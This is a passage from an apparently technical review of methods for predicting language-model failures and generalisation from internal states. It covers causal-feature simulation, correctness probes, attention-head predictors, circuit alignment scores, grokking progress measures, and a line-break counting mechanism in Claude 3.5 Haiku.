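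Developers can reduce the mismatch by building test sets from real usage or a trial release, and by updating the forecast as new queries arrive. They can also search for queries that cause failures, but Jones and colleagues point out that such a search may find queries that no user would send, or miss ones that users do send.

Agent evaluations measure performance on whole tasks, and one run can take hours, so sampling thousands of runs per task would be very expensive. The chance of failure may also change during a run. The published tests used single responses, multiple-choice questions and a small simulated world, so they provide little evidence about rare failures in long, open-ended work.

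## Predicting wrong answers from causal features inside the model

When a model gets one wording of a question right and another wrong, a forecaster with access to the model can look for the reason in how it computed each answer. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) tested a way to do this in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*. Researchers work out the intermediate steps a model uses to solve a task, then check whether it uses the same steps on an unfamiliar input. If it doesn't, its answer is probably wrong.

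The evidence for these steps is in the model's internal states, the lists of numbers it computes for each token at each layer. A causal feature is a part of these states that the model uses to produce its answer, so changing it changes the answer. Other parts may correlate with right answers without influencing them.

### Locating the steps of a price comparison

Most of the experiments used Llama 3 8B Instruct, a small open model from Meta. In one task, PriceTag, the model has to say whether an item's price lies between a lower and an upper bound. The method starts from a proposed solution with two intermediate variables, a lower check that is true if the price is above the lower bound and an upper check that is true if it is below the upper bound. The answer is yes only if both are true.

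The researchers then looked for these variables inside the model by swapping internal states between prompts. Suppose the model answers both of these correctly:

| Prompt | Range | Item | Lower check | Upper check | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | $5 to $10 | $3.00 | False | True | No |
| Source | $2 to $4 | $3.50 | True | True | Yes |

They run the model on the base prompt but replace part of its internal state with the matching part from the source prompt. If that part holds the lower check, the check becomes true and the answer changes to yes. If it holds the item's price instead, the answer stays no, because $3.50 is also below $5.

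A variable usually takes up only part of a state, so the swap replaces only certain directions within it:

new state = (I − QᵀQ) × base state + QᵀQ × source state

The rows of Q are the directions that hold the variable, and I is the identity matrix. The formula takes the values along those directions from the source state and keeps everything else from the base state. An algorithm called distributed alignment search adjusts Q until the answers after the swap match the ones the proposed solution predicts. Huang and colleagues trained Q on 10,000 pairs of prompts that the model answered correctly.

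On PriceTag, they located the lower check in layers 8 to 10 and the upper check in layers 11 and 12, both at the tokens for the item's price. When the lower check failed, the model seemed to answer "no" without using the upper check.

### Counterfactual simulation

Counterfactual simulation uses the located variables to test the model's answer to a new input. Suppose a prompt asks whether a £9 item falls within the range £4 to £12, and the model answers yes. If the model followed its usual steps, it checked the price against each limit and both checks came out true. The method copies the internal state that should hold the result of the lower check into other prompts, which the model has already answered correctly. Where the item was too cheap, the answer should change from no to yes. If it changes in 19 of 20 prompts, the score is 0.95 and the original answer is probably right. If it changes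 in only 6 of 20, the original yes probably came from something else. The method tests the upper check in the same way.

In the general formula, V is the part of the state that holds the variable, B is the background (everything else in the state), and Y is the answer:

P(Y|V) = Σ P(Y|V, B) P(B|V) = average of P(Y|V, B) over backgrounds

The sum over possible backgrounds reduces to a plain average because the backgrounds come from other prompts and so are independent of V. Output confidence, the probability that the model assigns to its own answer, uses only the prompt's own background. The invented numbers below show how the two measures can differ.

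| Probability of the expected answer | Prompt A | Prompt B |
|---|---|---|
| With the prompt's own background (confidence) | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| With background 1 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| With background 2 | 0.91 | 0.20 |
| With background 3 | 0.93 | 0.15 |
| With background 4 | 0.89 | 0.35 |
| Average over the four backgrounds | 0.92 | 0.40 |

The model is equally confident in both answers. But its answer to Prompt B depends mostly on the background, perhaps on the unfamiliar currency sign, so there is less reason to trust it.

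The expected answer can come from the input or from the model's own answer. Using the model's answer avoids the need to know the right one, but if the model gets the lower check wrong and then follows it faithfully, the wrong answer will pass the swap test. This approach also requires the model to answer before the test can begin.

### Value probing

Value probing is a cheaper method that needs no swaps on new inputs. The researchers train a linear classifier on correctly answered prompts to read the variable's value from its location. The score for a new input is the probability of the most likely value:

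score = max over i of P(V = vᵢ)

If the classifier gives the lower check a 98% chance of being true, the model has probably computed it clearly. If it gives 55%, the state lies close to the boundary between true and false, and the answer is more doubtful. A high score shows only that the variable has a clear value, which may still be wrong. A linear classifier can also be very confident about a state far from any it was trained on.

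### Three sources of evidence

Forecasters could instead use output confidence, which requires no training, but they would have to establish any link with correctness separately. *The Stepwise Informativeness Assumption* (2026) points out that a model's probabilities are defined without reference to which answers are valid.

An ordinary correctness probe is a small classifier trained on the tested model's internal states, with each answer labelled right or wrong. It resembles a black-box assessor, except that it uses those states. It needs examples of wrong answers, which may be scarce, but no theory of how the model solves the task. Researchers often apply it to the states at the last token of the prompt.

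Methods based on causal features need a theory of the task but no examples of wrong answers. Counterfactual simulation takes the most compute to use, since testing one answer against 20 backgrounds takes about 20 runs of the model, while value probing takes about half a run.

### Results on five tasks

Huang and colleagues compared these methods on five tasks. For each one, they made two changes to the prompts that left the correct method of solution the same:

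- **PriceTag.** They changed the currency sign or added typing errors.
- **Repeated names.** The model had to pick out the name that appeared only once in a sentence. They used the names of Chinese poets or reworded the question.
- **Cities.** The model had to name a city's country. They changed the language of the prompt or took all its worked examples from one country.
- **Multiple choice.** The questions came from MMLU. They relabelled the options "Alfa", "Bravo" and so on, or added a fifth option claiming that the correct answer was A.
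- **Harry Potter.** The model had to follow an instruction to pretend not to know the books. They used longer passages or reworded the question.

The model was right on 65% to 98% of the original prompts, and the changes lowered its accuracy by 1 to 27 percentage points. The table gives the AUC-ROC for the original prompts and for seven of the ten changes. For confidence and counterfactual simulation, it shows the best version of each method.

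| Prompts | Confidence | Ordinary probe | Value probing | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Original** | | | | |
| PriceTag | 0.804 | 0.955 | 0.888 | 0.907 |
| Repeated names | 0.935 | 0.822 | 0.804 | 0.999 |
| Cities | 0.836 | 0.895 | 0.603 | 0.924 |
| Multiple choice | 0.810 | 0.804 | 0.798 | 0.785 |
| Harry Potter | 0.682 | 0.940 | 0.774 | 0.919 |
| **Changed** | | | | |
| PriceTag, new currency | 0.631 | 0.627 | 0.777 | 0.856 |
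| Repeated names, Chinese poets | 0.767 | 0.607 | 0.611 | 0.997 |
| Cities, new language | 0.908 | 0.808 | 0.691 | 0.939 |
| Cities, examples from one country | 0.739 | 0.858 | 0.652 | 0.931 |
| Multiple choice, extra option | 0.770 | 0.694 | 0.774 | 0.810 |
| Harry Potter, longer passages | 0.931 | 0.830 | 0.846 | 0.860 |
| Harry Potter, reworded | 0.739 | 0.648 | 0.649 | 0.772 |

On the original prompts, ordinary probes did about as well as counterfactual simulation, and better on PriceTag. But the probes' scores fell much further when the prompts changed. On PriceTag, changing the currency sign lowered the ordinary probe's AUC-ROC from 0.955 to 0.627, but lowered counterfactual simulation's only from 0.907 to 0.856. A probe can learn any pattern that correlates with right answers in its training data, including patterns that disappear when the format changes.

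Counterfactual simulation performed best in eight of the ten changed conditions. Huang and colleagues report an average gain in AUC-ROC of 13.84% over earlier baselines. The individual results suggest that this is a gain in percentage points, from roughly 0.72 to 0.86. Value probing was much less reliable and often did worse than confidence.

The method still produces many false alarms when errors are rare. The test sets contained equal numbers of right and wrong answers, whereas the model got 91% of the PriceTag prompts right after the currency change. A method with an AUC-ROC of 0.86 might catch 80% of the wrong answers and wrongly flag 25% of the right ones. On 100 of these prompts, it would flag about 7 wrong answers and 23 right ones.

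A causal feature can also be a poor predictor. Some early states strongly influenced the answer but barely predicted whether it would be right, probably because the model computes them correctly even when its final answer is wrong. In a price comparison, the price itself might be one such state. Predicting errors requires a feature from a step that the model sometimes gets wrong.

### Where output confidence does as well

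On the original multiple-choice questions, confidence scored 0.810, slightly above every method that used causal features. The questions range from abstract algebra to international law, and the researchers could use only the model's mechanism for choosing among labelled options. That mechanism can work perfectly even when the model doesn't know the answer.

Confidence also did best on the Harry Potter task with longer passages. But the confidence measure that scored 0.931 there scored only 0.491, no better than guessing, when the researchers reworded the question. The best way to calculate confidence varied between conditions, so a forecaster facing a new kind of input would not know which to choose.

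The size of the change matters too. In another test on the cities task, all the worked examples came from one country, and the model then had to place a city from a different country.

| Country in the examples | Model's accuracy | Confidence | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vietnam | 89% | 0.933 | 0.932 |
| Italy | 87% | 0.911 | 0.929 |
| Zimbabwe | 82% | 0.898 | 0.947 |
| Suriname | 72% | 0.739 | 0.931 |

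With examples from Vietnam, the model was almost as accurate as on the original prompts, and confidence predicted wrong answers as well as causal features did, with a small fraction of the effort. The model made many more mistakes when the examples came from Suriname, and confidence became much less useful. Confidence is therefore a sensible default for short, constrained answers to familiar kinds of question, and causal features are worth the extra effort when inputs have changed enough to lower accuracy noticeably.

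### Correctness probes in reasoning models

Recent work on reasoning models mostly uses ordinary probes, because nobody has a step-by-step account of how these models produce thousands of tokens of reasoning. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) used a model's internal states to predict whether it would succeed before it wrote anything. They tested OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B on mathematics at three levels of reasoning effort. From the lowest to the highest level, its accuracy rose from 86.6% to 92.0%, but the AUC-ROC of a linear probe fell from 0.78 to 0.64. A more flexible probe recovered most of the loss, reaching 0.76.

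One explanation for the fall is that when reasoning is longer, more happens after the probe makes its forecast. If so, reading the model's internal states later should help. *Geometric Signatures of Reasoning* (2026) read them after the first 20% of each response and reached an AUC-ROC of 0.77 to 0.88 for three models with up to 7 billion parameters, though on only 86 questions.

Such scores can come from recognising hard questions, without any information about the attempt itself. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026), internal states from early in the reasoning added little to forecasts across questions once the baseline included question difficulty. They could still help distinguish right from wrong answers to the same question.

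The text of a model's reasoning can also predict failures nearly as well as its hidden states. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (Subhnil, Belkhiter et al., 2026) tested two Qwen3 reasoning models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, on hard mathematics problems. A probe that used hidden states from throughout the reasoning had an AUC-ROC of 0.81 for both models. A classifier that used only 11 features of the text, such as how often the model checked its work, scored 0.78 and 0.77. The probe's advantage was statistically significant but smaller than 0.05, the minimum the researchers had set in advance as worthwhile.

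#### Changes of dataset and domain

Some probes keep working on new datasets of a similar kind. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) trained probes on questions from TriviaQA, a general-knowledge test, and applied them to three other sets of factual questions. For both reasoning models (14 and 8 billion parameters), the probe's probabilities were better calibrated than the confidence the models stated in words. *Truth as a Trajectory* (2026) found that a classifier based on how a model's internal states changed during computation transferred to new datasets better, on average, than a linear probe.

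These results don't show that a probe trained on one domain will work in another. Lugoloobi and colleagues did not test transfer from mathematics to programming, and three sets of factual questions are more similar to TriviaQA than mathematics is to programming.

A probe can also fail within one subject if it has learned the wrong signal. *An Enigma of Artificial Reason* (2026) trained probes on a model that was checking solutions, to detect whether the model represented a solution's reasoning as valid. In the training examples, valid reasoning always came with a right answer and invalid reasoning with a wrong one. On solutions that reached a right answer by invalid reasoning, accuracy fell below 50%, apparently because the probes had learned to detect right answers.

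Swapping or changing a model's internal states helps show whether the model uses a signal that a probe has found. In *On Reasoning Correctness Directions*, Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026) trained a very small model, with 3 million parameters, to solve number puzzles by trying moves and backtracking. By the end of the reasoning, linear probes predicted whether the answer would be right with an AUC-ROC of about 0.94. But pushing the model's states in the directions associated with correctness did not consistently improve its answers.

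### What the causal method costs

Counterfactual simulation requires a mechanism that someone has already worked out. For the five tasks, Huang and colleagues could use solutions that earlier research had proposed and checked. Few practical tasks have such solutions, and Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, warn that the gap between what models can do and what researchers know about how they do it may widen as models grow. A partial mechanism can still help, as it did on the Harry Potter task, but it may add little, as the multiple-choice results show.

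The proposed mechanism can also be wrong or incomplete. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) argues that many supposedly causal features affect several behaviours at once, or have different effects on similar inputs. It cites a refusal feature that researchers found using chat conversations, but that failed to generalise to ordinary web text. Forecasters should therefore test a feature on deliberately changed inputs, even after showing that it is causal on familiar ones.

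The method also needs access to the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) and its internal states as it runs, so an outside evaluator of a closed model would need the developer's help. Even with full access, Huang and colleagues did not run counterfactual simulation on a model with 70 billion parameters because it required too much computing power.

Most of the tested tasks had answers of a few words, and PriceTag, one of the longer ones, needed only about 100 tokens. A long piece of work may involve thousands of intermediate variables that change as the model works. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) offers a possible way to handle longer reasoning by examining each step separately. For each step, it maps which internal features influenced which others, then uses the map's structure to predict whether the step is correct. This method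 replaces the proposed mechanism with a trained classifier, which may learn unreliable patterns, as other probes do.

### Inputs at the capability limit

Counterfactual simulation needs correct answers to start from. At a model's capability limit, correct answers are rare, so researchers may have too few to locate the mechanism that produces them, or the model may not have learned one. Huang and colleagues tested a model far from this limit. They changed the format of the prompts rather than the difficulty of the task, and the model still got more than half the answers right in every condition. Their results therefore concern lapses in a skill the model already has, and are more relevant to its reliability limit than to its capability limit.

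The method might still help to find a capability limit if the task has easy versions. In small Tower of Hanoi puzzles, for example, researchers could look for the internal states that record which disk is on top of each peg, then add disks until those states stop having the expected effect. That would give a warning based on the steps of the solution instead of a trend in scores.

Such a warning would not be conclusive. The model might switch to another method that also works, in which case the warning would be a false alarm. It might also track the disks correctly but choose a bad move, and a test of the tracking alone would miss that error.

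Subhnil and colleagues provide more direct evidence about problems beyond a model's ability. They took wrong attempts and had the model continue from the start of the problem and from many later points, usually eight times from each point. They called a failure a capability gap if, at every point, at most 10% of the continuations reached the right answer. They called it a near miss if the model could still have recovered at every point they tested. In a third group, the attempt became unrecoverable partway through.

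More than half of the wrong attempts were capability gaps, where the model could not solve the problem. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the correctness probe gave about 80% of these attempts at least a 50% chance of being right, compared with 47% of near misses, where the model could have solved the problem on another try. The probe was therefore less likely to flag capability gaps than near misses. A stricter cutoff would catch more failures but also flag more right answers. The labels are also uncertain, because eight failed attempts from the start of a problem are compatible with a true success rate of up to 31%.

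Internal states did contain some information about whether a problem was beyond the model. A classifier used a more detailed breakdown of the larger model's computation to distinguish capability gaps from attempts that became unrecoverable partway through. Its AUC-ROC was 0.72, compared with 0.67 for the best method that used no internal states. The classifier works only on finished attempts already known to be wrong, so it could help someone decide whether to retry a problem but could not predict the first failure.

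## Predicting generalisation from attention patterns and circuits

Two models can answer every question on a test correctly and still have learned different rules. A forecaster who sees only their scores can't know which will go wrong on new inputs where the rules give different answers. If the rules leave different traces inside the models, researchers may be able to tell the models apart using only inputs that both get right.

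Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, tested this idea on hundreds of small transformers, the type of network behind most language models.

### Two rules for bracket strings

In the main experiment, the models labelled strings of brackets as valid or invalid. A string is valid under a counting rule if it has as many opening brackets as closing ones. A nesting rule also requires each closing bracket to match an earlier opening bracket.

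| String | Counting rule | Nesting rule | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| (()()) | Valid | Valid | Training |
| (())) | Invalid | Invalid | Training |
|)(() | Valid | Invalid | Final test only |

Counting brackets and checking their nesting give the same answer on every training string, so a model could get them all right with either rule. The final test used 1,000 strings with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets in the wrong order, which a model that counts accepts and a model that checks nesting rejects.

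Li and colleagues trained 270 models with one to three layers and 53,000 to 153,000 parameters. The models also differed in their number of attention heads, their random starting weights, the order of their training data, and the strength of weight decay, a training penalty on large weights. All of them scored at least 99% on new strings of the kind they were trained on.

On the unfamiliar strings, 66 models accepted every string, exactly as the counting rule requires, and 28 rejected at least 90%, close to what the nesting rule requires. Another 18 followed a rule the researchers had not planned for, accepting a string if it began with an opening bracket. More than half of the models fell between these groups, so the rule a model follows is partly a matter of degree.

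The first-bracket rule would accept half of the invalid training strings, so those 18 models must have used a better method on familiar strings. They all had one layer and no weight decay. Li and colleagues suspect that the rule comes from a circuit that remains from early training and that the models suppress only on familiar strings. If so, a mechanism with no visible effect on a test can still determine a model's answers on other inputs.

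### Attention heads that track nesting

Transformers combine information from different tokens through attention heads. When a head processes a token, it assigns weights to that token and the ones before it, which determine how much information it takes from each. The bracket models gave their answer at an end-of-string marker, so Li and colleagues examined the weights each head assigned when processing that marker.

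They called a bracket a violation if the string up to and including it has more closing brackets than opening ones. In `(()))`, only the last bracket is a violation. An attention head tracks violations if a single cutoff separates its weights on violations from its weights on other brackets. For example, a head tracks the violation in this string if it gives the last bracket a weight of 0.6 and each of the other four a weight of 0.1.

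A head counted as hierarchical if it did this on at least 80% of the familiar strings that contained both violations and other brackets. Most of these heads were one of two types. Violation-detecting heads always give violations more weight. Sign-matching heads give violations more weight if the last bracket is a violation, and give the other brackets more weight if it is not. Of the models with hierarchical heads, 81% had only the sign-matching type.

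None of the one-layer models had a hierarchical head or learned the nesting rule. Among the 180 models with two or three layers, 96% of those with a hierarchical head followed the nesting rule on more than half of the unfamiliar strings. The absence of such a head was weaker evidence, because about a third of the models that mostly followed the nesting rule lacked one.

#### Predictions for new models

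Li and colleagues also predicted the rules of models they had not used to fit their predictors. They left out 120 models at random in one test and all 30 models with a particular combination of depth and weight decay in the other. The table gives the AUC-ROC for three kinds of evidence.

| Evidence | Models left out at random | New combination of depth and weight decay |
|---|---|---|
| Presence of a hierarchical head | 0.85 | 0.73 |
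| General attention statistics | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Depth, number of heads and weight decay | 0.95 | 0.54 |

The training settings alone gave the best predictions for models left out at random. A forecaster who has already tested many models trained in the same way therefore doesn't need to examine a new one's internals. For models trained with a new combination of settings, the settings predicted little better than chance, but the models' internals still helped.

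The general statistics, such as the largest attention weight and the share of attention on the last tenth of the string, described how attention was spread and did not refer to nesting. They predicted the rule slightly better than the hierarchical heads did, so the forecast did not depend on interpreting what the heads were doing.

### English questions

The second experiment used 79 models with about 19 million parameters each, trained to turn English statements into questions. Given "The bird does chase the cats that do sleep", a model should write "Does the bird chase the cats that do sleep?" It could get this right by moving either the first auxiliary verb or the main clause's auxiliary to the front.

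The two rules turn "The bird that doesn't sing does fly" into different questions. Moving the first auxiliary gives "Doesn't the bird that sing does fly?", and moving the main one gives "Does the bird that doesn't sing fly?" All 79 models were perfect on familiar sentences, but they split between the two rules on sentences like this one.

Li and colleagues looked for heads in the first three layers that put more than 20% of their attention on the main auxiliary in at least 80% of familiar sentences. Of the 79 models, 59 had at least one such head, and 76% of those 59 mostly followed the main-clause rule on unfamiliar sentences. Judging by the reported figures, about 40% of the other 20 did too.

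The signal is weaker than it might seem from the 76%, since about two-thirds of all the models followed the main-clause rule. However, essentially the only differences between the models were their random starting weights and data order, so their training settings could not have predicted which rule they learned. Predictions from the heads had an AUC-ROC of 0.76 on models left out of the fit.

### Heads that suppress the rule they predict

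A head that predicts the nesting rule might be part of the mechanism that carries it out. Li and colleagues tested this by ablation, which means removing part of a model's computation. They made every head spread its attention equally over all earlier tokens, which removes any attention pattern.

Ablating violation-detecting heads made models follow the nesting rule less often on unfamiliar strings, as expected, but ablating sign-matching heads made models follow it more often. The presence of sign-matching heads therefore indicated the nesting rule, even though the heads worked against it. Ablating one head at a time gave the same pattern with smaller effects.

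The researchers found this reversal in heads they classified by their behaviour on the unfamiliar strings. When they classified heads on familiar strings, as a forecaster would have to, ablating either type tended to weaken the nesting rule. The classifications differ partly because a quarter of the sign-matching heads switched to favouring violations on unfamiliar strings. The experiment shows that a predictive head can suppress the rule it predicts, but not that the heads a forecaster could identify usually do so.

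In the question models, ablating the predictive heads changed accuracy on unfamiliar sentences by less than one percentage point on average. These heads seem neither to implement nor to suppress the main-clause rule.

Ablation lowered accuracy on familiar bracket strings by only 0.6% on average but often changed the answers on unfamiliar ones, and the correlation between the two effects was 0.24. Li and colleagues suggest that the models have backup circuits that compensate on familiar strings but become unreliable on unfamiliar ones. An ablation that does no harm on familiar inputs is therefore weak evidence that the ablated mechanism doesn't matter.

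### Prediction without a causal account

Li and colleagues conclude that a forecast does not require a true account of how the model works. They compare their approach to genetics, where researchers observed many people and found a link between red hair and response to painkillers without first establishing a cause. They also point out that causal experiments can mislead, because disabling one part of a complex system may disturb others.

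Their results support this view for forecasts about models from a known population. They had hundreds of models to compare and could check which rule each followed. If a developer changes the architecture or training method, the link between a head and a rule may disappear. Even a new combination of depth and weight decay lowered the AUC-ROC of the hierarchical heads from 0.85 to 0.73.

Counterfactual simulation, which requires causal features, was more reliable than ordinary probes when the inputs changed. This doesn't contradict Li and colleagues' findings, because it involved predicting one model's answers to new inputs, while they predicted which rules new models would follow.

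Anyone who wants to change the behaviour needs a causal account. A developer who disabled sign-matching heads to try to remove the nesting rule could strengthen it instead. A causal account also matters more when there is only one model to study, because finding a correlation requires a population of models.

### The Circuit Alignment Score

Banerjee, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2026), in *Can Circuit Alignment Predict OOD Generalization?*, also compare many models, but they use circuits identified by intervention. They work with image classifiers and call each style of image a domain. Their main dataset, PACS, has seven kinds of object in four domains: photographs, art paintings, cartoons and sketches. They train each classifier on three domains and try to predict how well it will do on the fourth, the target domain.

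One hypothesis is that a classifier that recognises dogs in the same way in photographs and cartoons should also recognise them in sketches. If it uses one circuit for dogs in photographs and another for dogs in cartoons, it may fail when the style changes again.

#### From circuits to a score

The researchers start with existing networks trained on photographs and freeze their weights. They add small trainable modules, called adapters, to some of the later layers. For each class in each domain, they switch off one unit at a time and select the units that most affect the network's output for that class. They then measure how switching off each of these units changes those in the next adapter layer.

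The result is a graph of units and the strength of the connections between them. In most of the networks, it includes only adapter units, so it describes a small part of the computation.

A similarity function compares two graphs and returns a number from 0 to 1. Let Sᵢⱼ be the similarity between the circuit for class i in one domain and the circuit for class j in another. With c classes, the Circuit Alignment Score (CAS) is

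CAS = (1/c) × Σ Sᵢᵢ − (1/(c(c − 1))) × Σ Sᵢⱼ, where the second sum covers i ≠ j

The first part is the average similarity between circuits for the same class, and the second is the average similarity between circuits for different classes. The table shows an invented case with three classes.

| | Dog, cartoons | Horse, cartoons | Guitar, cartoons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog, photographs | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
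| Horse, photographs | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Guitar, photographs | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

The score is the same-class average minus the different-class average, or 0.80 − 0.23 = 0.57. The individual entries suggest that this model is more likely to confuse dogs with horses than with guitars.

#### Results for 48 classifiers

Banerjee and colleagues trained 48 classifiers, combining four architectures, four training objectives and three kinds of regularisation (measures against overfitting). They ranked the classifiers by their average score over pairs of training domains and compared this ranking with the classifiers' accuracy on the target domain. The table gives the rank correlations for PACS and for two datasets with more classes.

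| Predictor | PACS | Office-Home | DomainNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit Alignment Score | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| Accuracy on new images from the training domains | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| Best measure of activation similarity (CKA) | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.47 |

Banerjee and colleagues emphasise the comparison with CKA, which measures how similar two sets of internal activations are. They argue that such measures miss an important difference, because two networks can produce the same activations through different connections.

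Ordinary accuracy is a stronger baseline and takes almost no effort to measure. The circuit score still ranks the models better, but the practical gain may be small. With cartoons as the target domain, a developer who tested models in order of circuit score would find the best one within five tries, compared with seven using ordinary accuracy.

The evidence has statistical weaknesses too. The researchers tested significance with only 10 random permutations, so the smallest p-value they could obtain was about 0.09. Their correlations for individual target domains also differ between the main text and the appendix, with values of 0.83 and 0.88 for sketches.

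#### Which domains the score samples

The paper claims to predict accuracy from a model's weights alone, without data from the target domain. It also offers a mathematical guarantee that the ranking becomes more reliable as the number of sampled domains, M, increases. For two models, the chance of ranking them in the wrong order is at most

σ² / (M × m²)

where m is the average difference between their scores and σ is how much that difference varies between domains. If σ equals m, three domains give an upper limit of 33%.

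This formula assumes that researchers draw domains at random from all the domains where they want the model to work. The experiments use only the training domains and then test accuracy on a domain deliberately left out, so the training domains are not a random sample and the guarantee does not cover the experiments.

The experiments need no target data, as claimed. But following the theory would require sampling new domains and collecting labelled images from them, because the method builds a separate circuit for each class. In either case, the claim to use weights alone is too strong, because the method needs labelled images from the training domains to train the adapters and find the circuits.

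Banerjee and colleagues also checked how the ranking changes as they add training domains. Rankings from fewer domains increasingly agreed with the ranking from all of them, which was inevitable as the number of domains approached the total. The rankings also came closer to the true order of accuracy. Across the three datasets and three similarity functions, the rank correlation rose from about 0.4–0.5 with one domain to 0.64–0.89 with all of them. Some of this gain was to be expected, because with a single domain the score can't compare circuits across domains.

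Guaranteeing a correct ranking also requires assuming that models with higher accuracy across domains always have higher circuit scores. The researchers support this assumption with a proof for perfectly accurate models and with the correlations in their data. The correlations are fairly strong evidence for classifiers like these 48, but the assumption is unproven for imperfect models.

### Internal progress before a jump in accuracy

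Researchers have also examined a model's internals during training to track how it learns a rule. The best-known example involves grokking, in which a network first memorises its training data and only much later, often suddenly, learns to answer new questions.

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 113. For 100 and 20, the answer is 7. They used 30% of all possible pairs for training and the rest for testing. The transformer soon got every training pair right, but it did badly on the test pairs until about 10,000 epochs, or passes through the training data. Its accuracy on the test pairs then rose to nearly 100%.

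#### The rule the network learned

By examining the weights and internal states, Nanda and colleagues found that the network treats numbers as rotations around a circle. For inputs a and b, its score for a possible answer n is roughly

score(n) = Σ αₖ cos(2πk(a + b − n)/113)

The sum covers five values of k, which the researchers call key frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. Each αₖ is a positive weight.

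For 100 and 20, the correct answer, 7, makes a + b − n equal to 113. Every rotation is then a whole number of turns, so every cosine is 1. If all the weights are 1, the correct answer scores 5. For the wrong answer 8, the cosines partly cancel and the score is about −2.

Removing any key frequency made the network's answers worse, while removing everything else made them slightly better. This is strong evidence that the network uses the rule.

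#### Two measures of progress

Nanda and colleagues then measured the network's loss at earlier stages of training. Loss is a measure of error that is lower when the network gives the right answer a higher probability. Restricted loss is the loss when only the key frequencies are kept. Excluded loss is the loss on the training pairs when the key frequencies are removed, so it rises as the network stops relying on memory and starts to use the rule.

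| Epochs | Restricted loss | Excluded loss | Loss on new pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1,400 | High | Falls | High |
| 1,400 to 9,400 | Starts to fall | Rises | Stays high |
| 9,400 to 14,000 | Keeps falling | Levels off | Drops suddenly |

The excluded loss began to rise about 8,000 epochs before the network improved on new pairs. The rule had developed gradually, and the sudden improvement came as weight decay removed what the network had memorised.

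These measures would not have given a forecaster 8,000 epochs of warning, because Nanda and colleagues identified the key frequencies from the finished network. Barez and colleagues note that researchers usually derive progress measures this way and then apply them to earlier stages of training. The key frequencies might also have been hard to identify early, since the weights did not concentrate sharply on a few frequencies until the last phase. Nanda and colleagues say they have no general way to predict when such a jump will happen.

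Later work explained grokking as a competition between a circuit that memorises and one that generalises, in which weight decay favours the more efficient circuit. As Barez and colleagues recount, this theory predicted two new effects that experiments then confirmed. In ungrokking, a network that has learned to generalise goes back to memorising, and in semi-grokking, the delayed improvement stops short of full accuracy. These successful predictions were only for small networks on simple tasks.

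### Misleading a model's counting mechanism

Understanding a mechanism can also help researchers predict which inputs will make a model fail. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku decides where to break lines in text with a fixed line width. The model receives tokens, not a picture of the page, so it has to keep track of how many characters are on the current line.

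In one example, lines hold up to 50 characters and the current line has 42. Adding a space and "tin" would bring it to 46, so the word fits. Adding a space and "aluminum" would bring it to 51, so the model should start a new line.

Gurnee and colleagues found internal states that represent the number of characters in the line so far, and attention heads that compare this number with the line width. To test whether the model uses the count, they replaced its internal value with values typical of other counts. This changed where the model broke the line.

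#### A prediction from the attention heads

Some of the heads involved in counting normally attend from one line break to the previous one. The researchers examined these heads on a wide range of text and found that in records of code changes, the heads attended instead to @@, the symbol pair that separates sections.

This suggested that inserting @@ into ordinary prose would disrupt the count. When the researchers did this in the aluminum example, keeping the line the same length, the heads attended to the symbols and the model no longer predicted a line break. The symbols also misled the model when the researchers asked it directly which of two lines was shorter.

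To check whether any odd insertion would have the same effect, the researchers tried 180 pairs of characters. Most reduced the probability of a line break only moderately, and a line break usually remained the most likely prediction. The few pairs that had a large effect were mostly ones common in code. Pairs that drew more attention from the counting heads tended to disrupt the prediction more.

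This is a real prediction about inputs, made for a single model without comparing it to a population of models. An ordinary test of line breaking probably wouldn't include @@ mid-sentence. But the prediction gave no probability of failure, and the researchers found the other disruptive pairs by trying them. They also don't report how many similar guesses failed, so we can't tell from this example how reliable the approach is.

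### Extending the methods to larger models

The bracket and question models are tiny by current standards, and the image classifiers are specialised. Claude 3.5 Haiku is much larger, but Anthropic has since released far stronger models. Li and colleagues expect their method to be harder to use on large models, where a single attention head matters less.

The method also needs many comparable models. A laboratory can train 270 bracket models cheaply, but not 270 versions of a leading language model. Researchers might use smaller models from the same family or many fine-tuned versions of one model, but they would have to show that the same internal signs predict behaviour in the model they care about, because similar models can differ in unexpected ways. *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs*, a follow-up to the counting study, found that size alone does not determine how well open models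 handle line breaks.

Li and colleagues also knew two candidate rules in advance and could construct inputs for which the rules gave different answers. Even in that simple setting, 18 models followed a third rule. For a task such as writing software, nobody has a complete list of the rules a model might have learned. The Circuit Alignment Score doesn't need such a list, but it requires a fixed set of classes, which open-ended tasks don't have.

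Gurnee and colleagues recommend choosing tasks that a model does consistently well, because its mechanisms are then likely to be clearer. Like counterfactual simulation, studying mechanisms is therefore less suited to tasks at a model's capability limit.

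## Testing a forecast and choosing between methods

Each method described so far has predicted some results well and others badly. Before relying on one, a forecaster should test it on similar past cases, under rules that prevent anyone from adjusting the method to fit the answers.

### Fixing the forecast in advance

Before seeing any results, the forecaster writes down the quantity to predict, the version of the system, the harness, the tasks, the scoring rule and the number of runs. The harness matters because the forecasts for SWE-bench Verified missed by 20 points with one kind of harness and by 6 with another. The forecaster also names a simple baseline to beat, which could be the current best score or a straight trend line when predicting a future score, or the system's average success rate when predicting success on single tasks.

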